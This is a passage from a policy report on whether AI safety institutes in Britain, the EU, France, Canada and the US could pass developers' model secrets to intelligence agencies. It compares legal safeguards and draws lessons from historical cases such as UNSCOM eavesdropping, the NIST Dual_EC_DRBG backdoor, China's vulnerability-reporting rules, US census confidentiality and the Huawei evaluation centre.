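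GCHQ can then reuse the prompt for another purpose, because section 19(2) lets a service use information obtained for one function in connection with any of its others. GCHQ's other main function is signals intelligence, which includes interfering with equipment and intercepting communications. The NCSC received the prompt to judge a risk, but GCHQ's intelligence staff could use it to target a foreign organisation that runs the same model. They would need any warrant the operation itself required, but not permission to reuse the prompt. The section therefore removes purpose limitation between the defensive and offensive halves of the agency, where a developer would most want it.

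GCHQ may also pass the prompt on, because section 19(5) allows it to disclose information for the proper discharge of its functions or for criminal proceedings. GCHQ routinely works with the NSA, so it could lawfully give the American agency a French company's secrets from a British safety test. No public source shows that this has happened.

The threshold for disclosure can be low in practice. HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, the British tax authority's staff manual, allows staff to hand over requested information once the intelligence service gives "a basic explanation" of why it needs it. A dedicated statute makes it a crime for officials to disclose tax records without authority. If intelligence services can obtain even those records so easily under section 19, a developer cannot expect an ordinary confidentiality agreement to offer more protection. The manual binds only the tax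 authority, though, and UK AISI could ask for much more before sharing anything.

### What section 20 saves

Section 20 preserves some limits by keeping the older legal duties of the heads of the services. GCHQ's head must still ensure that it obtains and discloses information only so far as its functions require, but GCHQ itself judges what is necessary. Its functions are also wide, covering national security, serious crime, and Britain's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad. An American developer's plans could arguably fall under the last of these.

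A disclosure must also comply with data protection law. That law could protect customers' conversations or a list of a company's staff if UK AISI held them, although it has an exemption for national security. It would do little to protect model weights, test scores or a method of defeating a safeguard, because these are not usually personal data. Section 20 also leaves in place certain prohibitions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, such as those on revealing intercepted communications, which an evaluator is unlikely to hold.

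None of these savings protects trade secrets as such.

### What an agreement with UK AISI can still do

Section 19 allows disclosure but does not require it, so UK AISI can refuse a request from GCHQ. Ministers could also adopt a public policy that UK AISI will refuse all requests for developers' information. Such a policy would not give developers a right to sue, but breaking it would be politically damaging and might end the voluntary agreements.

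Section 19 also covers only information. An official who lets GCHQ run a live model through the institute's account is sharing access, which the section arguably does not cover. A clause that limits the account to named testers and bans operational use might therefore remain enforceable where a secrecy clause would not. Section 19 would cover handing over a copy of the weights, since the weights are information.

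A developer does best to limit what the institute holds. If the model and logs stay on the company's servers, or in a sealed enclave of the kind UK AISI has tried with Anthropic, the institute has less to pass on. The agreement could also require the institute to delete its notes by a fixed date. A clause requiring the institute to tell the developer about any disclosure might also be valid, because it would not restrict the disclosure itself, but officials would probably resist revealing what interests GCHQ.

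These are readings of the statute's text, and no known court case has applied it to an AI evaluation. A developer might argue, for example, that section 19(6) excuses only the person who discloses the information and that GCHQ still owes its own duty of confidence. GCHQ would answer that section 19(2) expressly authorises the reuse, and a British court would probably accept that argument.

### Who checks the transfer

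Several bodies oversee GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects its use of intrusive powers and its decisions to keep software flaws secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines its policies and operations. Any person or company that suspects unlawful conduct can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

This system provides little check on a voluntary handover. GCHQ needs no warrant to receive information that another official offers, so no judge reviews the transfer in advance. A developer that has not heard of the transfer is unlikely to complain to the tribunal, and it cannot find out through a freedom of information request because information relating to GCHQ is exempt.

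Oversight of the institute itself is weaker. In January 2026, Narayan declined to tell a member of Parliament which companies had given early access to their models, saying that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The intelligence committee scrutinises the agencies and departmental committees scrutinise the institute, but none has a clear duty to examine what passes between the agencies and the institute. Publishing an annual count of UK AISI's section 19 disclosures would help close this gap without revealing their contents.

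UK AISI also shares findings with other countries, as planned in its founding paper. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered its expertise to other governments to help make frontier models safe, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. UK AISI can help with testing methods without revealing anything about a company. But a detailed report on one company's model would reveal information about that company, and the receiving country's laws would determine which agencies could read it.

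### The European Union's power to evaluate

Unlike UK AISI, the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can require developers to give it access to their models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate EU-wide risks or, if the documents it has requested are not enough, to check whether the developer is complying with the law. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

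A request for access under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Article 92 is poorly suited to examining unreleased models. UK AISI's voluntary agreements give more access to them.

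The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. They must be independent of AI developers, but the criteria do not mention intelligence agencies. The Commission can choose these experts from the Act's scientific panel, whose members face stricter rules. In their work for the panel, members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, which would bar them from running tests at an agency's request. They must also publish a declaration of interests.

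### Article 78 and its limits

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. These rules come closer to purpose limitation than anything in section 19 or the published parts of the American process. The EU's treaties also bind officials of EU institutions to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

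The duty does not affect the exchange of information and warnings between the Commission and the member states, so a warning about a dangerous model could reach 27 governments. The Commission and the member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have suitable confidentiality arrangements.

National security is the largest gap. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" a state entrusts with the task. Unlike the NCSC, the AI Office has no intelligence agency beside it, but some national authorities that receive its information may. If a member state gave one of those authorities a national security role, the Act would not govern how it carried out that role. It is unclear whether the authority could then use a developer's secrets for that purpose. The developer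 could argue that the authority received them under the Act and that Article 78 still applied.

A 1992 competition case about Spanish banks suggests how far such an argument might go. The European Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use companies' confidential replies to the Commission as evidence in their own proceedings. But it accepted that officials need not suffer "acute amnesia", and could treat what they had read as a reason to open an investigation. The ban on using the replies as evidence limits authorities in court, where a judge can exclude them, but no judge controls how an intelligence analyst uses the memory of how a safeguard failed.

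### France's institute under the security secretariat

France at first appears to have the weakest separation. In January 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, and put two bodies in charge: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, on behalf of the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA has no legal personality and coordinates four existing bodies: the national cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms.

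The secretariat is a security body but not an intelligence service. Its agency ANSSI defends networks, while a separate service, the DGSE, handles foreign signals intelligence. In Britain, GCHQ does both. A French tester who asks ANSSI about a flaw has therefore not yet told the DGSE.

The separation is far from complete. ANSSI works with the DGSE and the domestic intelligence service in a centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, and the Internal Security Code allows public authorities to give the intelligence services information they need for their missions. INESIA's structure makes such transfers more visible than they would be inside one agency, but does not prevent them.

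### Canada's research institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (also abbreviated CAISI, like the American centre) opened in November 2024 within the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. UK AISI had announced a partnership with it that May. The Canadian institute works mainly through two research programmes. CIFAR, a research charity, runs one, and the National Research Council runs the other under government direction. Because of this focus on research, the institute probably holds fewer of developers' secrets than UK AISI does.

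Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, much as GCHQ includes the NCSC. The institute's interest in cyber security makes that centre a natural partner. There is no public evidence that CSE has received a developer's model or test results from the institute.

Under the Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act, a federal body may send information to the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) and other listed institutions if it is satisfied that this will help them deal with activities that undermine Canada's security. The sender must also consider the effect on privacy. This test is narrower than Britain's, which allows disclosure for any of the intelligence service's functions. A general report on a model's abilities might not meet the Canadian test. Canada also requires both the sender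 and the recipient to keep records of each disclosure and give copies to an independent review agency every year. Britain could adopt the same record-keeping rule without changing what its officials may share.

### The arrangements compared

| Evaluator | Host body | Intelligence link | Confidentiality rule | Route for onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, after the move announced in July 2026 | Work with the NCSC, part of GCHQ; staff who move between the two | Agreements with developers, which section 19 can override | Direct disclosure to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6 for any of their functions |
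| EU AI Office | European Commission | None of its own; member states control national security | Article 78 of the AI Act and officials' duty of secrecy | Exchanges and warnings to member states; regulators abroad under confidentiality arrangements |
| INESIA (France) | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | ANSSI's work with the intelligence services | General law on professional and business secrets | Disclosure under the Internal Security Code |
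| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | Possible work with CSE's cyber centre; no documented transfer | General federal law and project agreements | Disclosure to CSE on security grounds, with records for a review agency |
| CAISI (United States) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NSA membership of the TRAINS Taskforce when it began; joint advice with the NSA | Trade Secrets Act and agreements with developers | Access for the intelligence director under Executive Order 12333, unless other law excludes it |

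## What happened when inspectors and testers served intelligence agencies?

There is no documented case of an intelligence agency misusing an AI evaluation, but agencies have used weapons inspectors, a standards body and vulnerability databases in comparable ways. American agencies reportedly hid listening equipment in a United Nations monitoring system in Iraq. The NSA gave NIST a cryptographic algorithm that could be broken by whoever chose its constants. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report software flaws to the government, and those reports can reach an intelligence ministry.

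### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to check that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time, but it started without an approved budget. Governments therefore lent it almost all of its staff and much of its equipment, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that later replaced it. TIME reported that Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

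In 1995 an Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that hid them also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to listen to their radios. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners around Iraq to record the transmissions, in an operation code-named Shake the Tree. They delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, as Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*.

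The scanners put inspectors in danger, and the British analysts were tired of reviewing thousands of hours of mostly useless tape. According to TIME, agents of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq in March 1998 as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the NSA's headquarters. The inspectors had asked for help with listening, but the NSA received the new recordings first.

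UNSCOM had complained about losing control of the results well before that. Gellman (1999) quotes a memo that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, gave to the director of the CIA in September 1996. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and that the agencies had denied it the data.

### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM's leaders knew about Shake the Tree, but they reportedly did not know about another operation, which Gellman (1999) described in The Washington Post on 2 March. His account relies on unnamed officials and classified documents.

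UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman reports that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwave beams are narrow and hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites, so a well-placed hilltop relay was valuable.

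The intercepted messages were ordinary military traffic, mostly unrelated to banned weapons. One official told Gellman that the United States did not want its access to depend on "a multinational body that might or might not continue to operate". Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspection, but thought that discovery was unlikely and that the stakes in Iraq were high enough to go ahead.

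According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told only one of UNSCOM's leaders, the American deputy chairman Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer was on loan from the State Department, as he says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). He did not return Gellman's calls. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. Ekeus's Australian successor, Richard Butler, refused to comment publicly, but associates quoted him as saying that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

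The American position changed during these weeks. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that in January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed the eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about, but that officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' mission. A senior official said that everyone the United States had placed in UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM, although American officials debriefed them afterwards. When Gellman asked about the relays, government spokesmen would not repeat the categorical denial. The American government admitted Shake the Tree, but the public evidence for the hidden antennas, though good, is incomplete.

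### What replaced UNSCOM

UNSCOM had already left Iraq when these reports appeared. It withdrew its staff just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq then refused to let inspectors back. The reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, and the Arms Control Association wrote at the time that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility. But the spying was only one of several causes of UNSCOM's end. China, France and Russia already wanted a less confrontational body, and Ekeus later blamed the British government, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

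In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) changed three things that had given intelligence agencies access to UNSCOM.

Most of the staff became UN employees. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, they could neither seek nor receive instructions from any government. Governments could still lend experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

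Only the chairman or one small office could receive intelligence. The head of that office would assess it and share sensitive material only with people the chairman chose. The plan required the flow to be "one-way only", but inspectors could still talk to the agencies to clarify a tip or say what kind of information would help. This exception weakened the rule because inspectors could reveal a lot through their questions. For example, an inspector who asks for satellite images of a particular building tells the agency which building looks suspicious.

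UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment, so a foreign government no longer installed and maintained its main monitoring tools. Member states still supplied ground-penetrating radar and a few other special instruments.

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq only from late 2002 until 2003, so its work was a short test of these rules. Even so, according to its review, an inspection body must both be independent and look independent, because staff on loan give the impression of serving their own governments first. The long gap in inspections also did harm, since Iraq worked on banned missiles while the inspectors were away between 1999 and 2002, according to the same review.

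### The random-number standard at NIST

The second case took place inside NIST, which now houses CAISI. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages.

The algorithm starts with a secret number, *s*, and two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It is easy to multiply a point by a number to get another point on the curve, but practically impossible to work backwards from the two points to the number. In each round, the algorithm multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the result's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies *P* by *s* and keeps that result's horizontal coordinate as the secret number for the next round.

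Whoever picks the points can choose *Q* and a number *d*, then set *P* equal to *dQ*. If this person sees one output and reconstructs the point *sQ*, they can multiply it by *d* to get *dsQ*, which equals *sP*. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next secret number, so they can predict every later output. The algorithm leaves 16 bits out of each output, so reconstructing *sQ* means trying up to 65,536 possibilities, but a computer can do this quickly and check each guess against the next output. Everyone else sees only *P* and *Q* and can't find *d*.

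In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this attack at a conference, using points they had chosen themselves. The standard did not explain how its author had picked NIST's points, and Shumow and Ferguson could not know whether anyone held the matching number for those points. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. NIST kept the algorithm for another six years.

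The NSA wrote the algorithm. *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014), a set of slides by a NIST cryptographer, states that the NSA provided the algorithm and that NIST had many reasons to reject or change it. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the back door was deliberate. NIST then told people to stop using the algorithm, and formally withdrew it in April 2014. About 70 government vendors had still been using it seven months before the withdrawal, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

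The mathematics proves that a back door was possible. The NSA's authorship and the leaked documents make it likely that the agency intended one, but they do not show which messages, if any, it read that way. Someone else later took advantage of a similar weakness in firewall software made by Juniper Networks, a network equipment company. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced *Q* in Juniper's version of the algorithm, which could let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

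### How NIST changed its dealings with the NSA

NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The committee recruited a panel of outside experts, each of whom wrote a separate report. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), the experts concluded that NIST had ignored security concerns in 2006 because it lacked expertise in parts of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

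Federal law directs NIST to consult the NSA, partly to avoid conflicting standards, and the committee did not tell NIST to stop. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and involve outside researchers more. *VCAT report on NIST's process review* (Laurie, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes the committee as saying that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". If NIST cannot do this alone, it can ask the wider cryptographic community for help.

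NIST (2015) reported back to the committee on its response the following February. In March 2016 it published a final description of its standards process, which lists transparency, openness and balance among its principles. These reforms rely on experts outside government to read a draft before NIST adopts it. Two Microsoft employees had already found the problem from the published text in 2007, but NIST was free to ignore them.

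### China's vulnerability databases

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), a civilian intelligence agency, runs CNNVD, a public database of software vulnerabilities. It resembles the National Vulnerability Database that NIST runs in the United States. Computer users can check either one to learn which products have flaws.

Recorded Future, a commercial threat-intelligence company, found that China's database usually published much faster than the American one, listing a flaw an average of 13 days after its first disclosure, compared with 33 days, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *New research finds China tampering with public vulnerability data* (2018). The company's researchers then looked at the exceptions. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) studied 300 catalogued flaws and concluded that the MSS probably assessed the most dangerous ones for use in hacking before it published them. They reasoned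 that, because the database usually published within two weeks, there had to be some reason for holding back a serious flaw.

The method measures delays in listing flaws that were already public elsewhere, so it cannot count flaws that the ministry kept entirely secret. A delay also does not prove that anyone used the flaw.

The database's managers then changed its records, which made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reported in March 2018 that they had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 flaws that the earlier study had identified as outliers. That was all but one of the outliers, according to SC Media's *Chinese Ministry of State Security caught manipulating critical CVE data*. The researchers then found 74 more outliers, and the managers had altered 71 of those too. Recorded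 Future took the changes as implicit confirmation of its findings, and at the least they show that someone wanted to hide the delays.

### The 48-hour rule

Until 2021, companies could choose whether to report flaws to these databases. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since that September, require companies doing business in China to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may tell a product's maker about a flaw but may not publish it before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Since the maker must then report the flaw, the ministry usually learns of it before anyone has fixed it. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company failed to report a serious flaw in the widely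 used software Log4j.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, used the regulation, the databases' rules and the membership lists of participating organisations to trace where the reports can go. The industry ministry must share reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with China's national computer emergency response centre. The centre shares the contents of its own database with partner organisations so that they can build better defences for their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS bureau that runs CNNVD, and Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

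The MSS also gets software flaws more directly, from 151 cybersecurity companies it has recruited to support its database, up from 15 in 2016. Companies in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the minimum requirements for all 151 companies total 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Because these figures are quotas, the actual numbers could be higher, or lower if some companies miss their targets.

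From 2018 to 2020, the emergency centre published a few hundred flaws a year in its database for industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published only ten. If the industry ministry were passing reports to the makers, they would eventually release patches and the centre could publish the flaws. Cary and Del Rosso infer that many makers are not hearing about them. One foreign company told them that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws others had found in its products.

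Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day vulnerabilities, and considered the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The USCC, which advises the US Congress, states more definitely in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. There is strong public evidence that the MSS can get the reports, but nobody outside China has publicly traced a flaw from a company's mandatory report to a hacking operation.

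The system also has a plausible defensive use. Cary and Del Rosso say that if security companies can read all the reports, they can detect attacks before a patch exists, which would give China an advantage over the United States. Publicity led to reform at the UN and NIST but has not done so in China. The reporting rule was still in force when Recorded Future (2025) described it, and the MSS was offering researchers money, certificates and honorary titles for their findings.

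### Which lessons apply to AI evaluations

AI developers' position differs from Iraq's. The UN imposed inspections on Iraq after a war, and Iraq's army was an intelligence target. American developers volunteer for tests, and the law restricts what US intelligence agencies may collect about them. An agency would usually be more interested in what their models can do to a foreign network than in the companies themselves. A French or Chinese developer is more exposed to US intelligence collection, since it is not a US person and its government may be a target. But France is an ally, and no Security Council resolution forces a French company to admit American inspectors.

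James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, told Gellman that UNSCOM was no precedent for other arms control because other arrangements were voluntary. That difference makes spying more dangerous for an AI evaluator. Iraq faced bombing and sanctions if it shut the inspectors out, but a developer that discovers spying can decline the next test, at least under the current American order.

UNMOVIC's staffing rule does not suit a national evaluator well. CAISI is part of a government, so it cannot forbid its staff to take instructions from one. The president can direct both CAISI and the NSA. An evaluator can still employ its own specialists, own its testing tools and send all contact with intelligence agencies through one office. Agencies could then no longer use loans of staff or equipment as cover, though a superior could still order both sides to cooperate.

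UNSCOM's other lesson still applies despite the difference. If Gellman's sources are right, Ekeus and Butler sincerely but wrongly believed that nobody was misusing the camera relays. The head of an AI evaluator could make the same mistake, so developers need evidence other than that person's word. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers helps because the developer controls the machines and the records, whereas the Iraqis could inspect the relays but Americans had built them.

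The NIST case is the closest match, since it involves the same institute, the same intelligence agency and an American public that was supposed to benefit. It also exposes a weakness in one-way flow, because the NSA did harm through the advice it gave NIST, without needing to take information out. In an AI evaluation, an agency specialist might supply a cyber test that leaves out a technique the agency wants to keep using. The model would pass, and the developer would not know to fix the problem. No such case has been documented, but a rule that blocks only outgoing information would allow it.

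NIST's remedy for bad advice would only partly work for CAISI. CAISI could hire enough experts to question the NSA's tests, though its small budget makes that difficult. But it cannot ask the world's researchers to check a classified benchmark. A small group of cleared experts from outside the intelligence agencies could do some of that checking, but researchers without clearance could not discover a flaw the way two Microsoft researchers did in 2007.

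China's rule is compulsory, while the US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI is voluntary, and American and British agencies have formal processes for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The Chinese case therefore doesn't show that every report to a government ends up with its hackers. But the route that Cary and Del Rosso traced does not depend on reporting being compulsory. The industry ministry shares reports with an emergency centre, which shares them with partners, including an intelligence office. A developer that agrees to let CAISI share findings "for defensive purposes" should ask for the names of the recipients and of anyone they may pass the findings to.

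## Which organisational barriers have worked, and could they be used here?

The US census has the strongest barrier of this kind. By law, the Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act had not changed this. The barrier failed in the 1940s, when Congress opened the records for use in the war. Auditors checked the independence of Britain's test centre for Huawei equipment every year, but they never examined whether it was independent of GCHQ. Chemical weapons inspectors rely more on limiting what they see and take away.

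### The census rule

Section 9 of Title 13 of the US Code bars Commerce Department staff from using census answers "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". They also may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or let anyone except sworn Commerce employees examine individual reports. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, whereas the Trade Secrets Act allows at most one year in prison.

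The limit on use also protects respondents from the rest of the Commerce Department. Under the statute's wording, a sworn official from another Commerce bureau might be allowed to see a company's form, but could not use it to investigate the company's exports. A developer would want the same protection, because CAISI and the export control officials are both part of the department.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), first passed in 2002, extends a similar rule to other agencies. If an agency promises to use information only for statistics, its staff may not use it for anything else or disclose it in identifiable form without the respondent's informed consent. CAISI could not simply make that promise to developers, because the act defines statistical work as describing groups without identifying their members, and a safety test is about one company's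 model.

### How the rule failed, and how it held

The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the commerce secretary give census records to any government agency that asked for them in writing for use in the war. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed this from archived records in 2007. The bureau had already given the Army neighbourhood-level counts that helped it remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Those counts named nobody, so the ordinary confidentiality rule would not have stopped the bureau from sharing them. The wartime provision expired in 1947.

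Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. The Commerce Department asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions the executive branch follows, whether the act could force it to hand over census records. The office's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) concluded that neither section 215 nor any other part of the act could do so. The FBI agreed with the Commerce Department, but the Justice Department's National Security Division argued that a section 215 order might cover the records.

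The Office applied a test from 1944, under which a general law about government records does not override census confidentiality without "very clear language". Section 215 does not mention the census. By contrast, section 508 of the same act let senior Justice Department officials seek court orders for confidential records held by the Department of Education, "notwithstanding" the laws that protected them. Congress therefore knew how to remove such a protection.

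The opinion did not consider whether agencies could get the same information by surveillance or from third parties. It stayed secret for five years, until the Justice Department released it after a four-year court fight with a privacy group, according to Associated Press' *Legal opinion upheld privacy protections of census data*. A later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. In 2018 Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, asked whether Trump's Justice Department still agreed with it, according to WGBH's *Confidentiality of Responses to U.S. Census May Come Up for Renewed Debate* (2018).

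### Would a census rule suit an AI evaluator?

A new law on AI evaluations would start with weaker support, because the Office relied on more than a century of census laws and decades of consistent practice, and expressly limited its conclusion to census records. But the Office also cited two of its older opinions on business secrets, and those opinions would help a developer.

In 1988 the Office decided that the Food and Drug Administration could not give companies' trade secrets to the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, despite a general law requiring agencies to give him information. A 1980 opinion concerned safety reports from vehicle manufacturers. The law protecting these reports banned disclosure in the same words as the Trade Secrets Act, and the Office concluded that an earlier version of the general law on sharing between agencies did not override the ban.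 It reasoned that "firms will be less willing to submit correct and complete information" if they expect regulators to see it. A CAISI lawyer who wanted to refuse a request from the NSA could cite the 1980 opinion, although it concerned regulators, not intelligence agencies.

The census also shows why an informal agreement between CAISI and the NSA would be a poor substitute for a law. In 1952 the Census Bureau and the National Archives agreed to keep census records closed for 72 years. In 1973 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the archivist could open them after 50 years anyway, because a statute allowed it. Congress had to pass another law in 1978 to give the agreement legal force.

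Defining the permitted purpose is the harder problem. The Census Bureau can do its whole job without showing any forms to a security agency. But an evaluator that finds a model able to break into hospital networks has to warn the people who defend those networks, some of whom work for intelligence agencies. The permitted purpose would therefore have to be broader than statistics, which would give officials more room to stretch it.

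### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, England, in November 2010 to find flaws in the Chinese company's equipment before British telephone and internet networks relied on it. Huawei owned and funded the centre. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sponsored the staff's security clearances, at the level required for intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months.

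In 2013, Parliament's intelligence committee thought that GCHQ should employ the testers, but the national security adviser, Kim Darroch, disagreed. His review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concluded that the testers could see all of Huawei's code and talk to its engineers only because Huawei employed them. Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have obstructed outsiders. Darroch instead recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that an oversight board commission a yearly audit.

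The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

HCSEC did well as a test centre. It found serious flaws in 2019, and Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it was satisfied overall but reported four lapses. In one, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late.

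The auditors did not ask whether the centre was independent of GCHQ. The board also left access to the building and its computer systems out of the audit's scope, so a clean result gave no information about who could have copied Huawei's code.

GCHQ was closely involved in the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). It directed the centre's research into testing tools, which was outside the remit of the HCSEC Oversight Board. The board also wrote openly that the centre gave the government "insight into Huawei's UK strategies and product ranges".

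The centre's reporting rule was better for Huawei. From 2012, the centre reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British networks could protect themselves, and it did so in 2019. During the delay, part of GCHQ knew more than Huawei about a flaw in Huawei's equipment. Darroch's review had counted 140 countries that used the company's products. The delay had a good defensive purpose, and there is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited the flaw.

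Oversight of that choice would have been narrow, because the NCSC's chief executive chaired the Huawei board and, according to IPCO, also oversees the official who chairs GCHQ's board on keeping flaws secret. It is unclear whether any of the centre's findings went through GCHQ's process.

An AI developer could copy parts of this arrangement by having government-vetted testers work on its premises and report each flaw to everyone at once. But American tests are voluntary, whereas Huawei had a strong reason to accept GCHQ's role because it needed the British government's approval to keep selling to British networks.

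### Chemical weapons inspections

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons. Plant owners worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this with "managed access". In a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present, so inspectors do not learn the plant's recipe. If the state does not give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it is withholding is unrelated to weapons.

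The treaty also limits what happens to information afterwards. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors take away only the minimum they need, and the organisation shares it internally only with staff who need to know. The director-general reports every year on how the organisation handles confidential information. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

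States that receive information from the OPCW must protect it according to its classification. A special commission settles disputes over breaches, under procedures in the OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019). But the OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches, so a company that lost a secret could not claim compensation from it.

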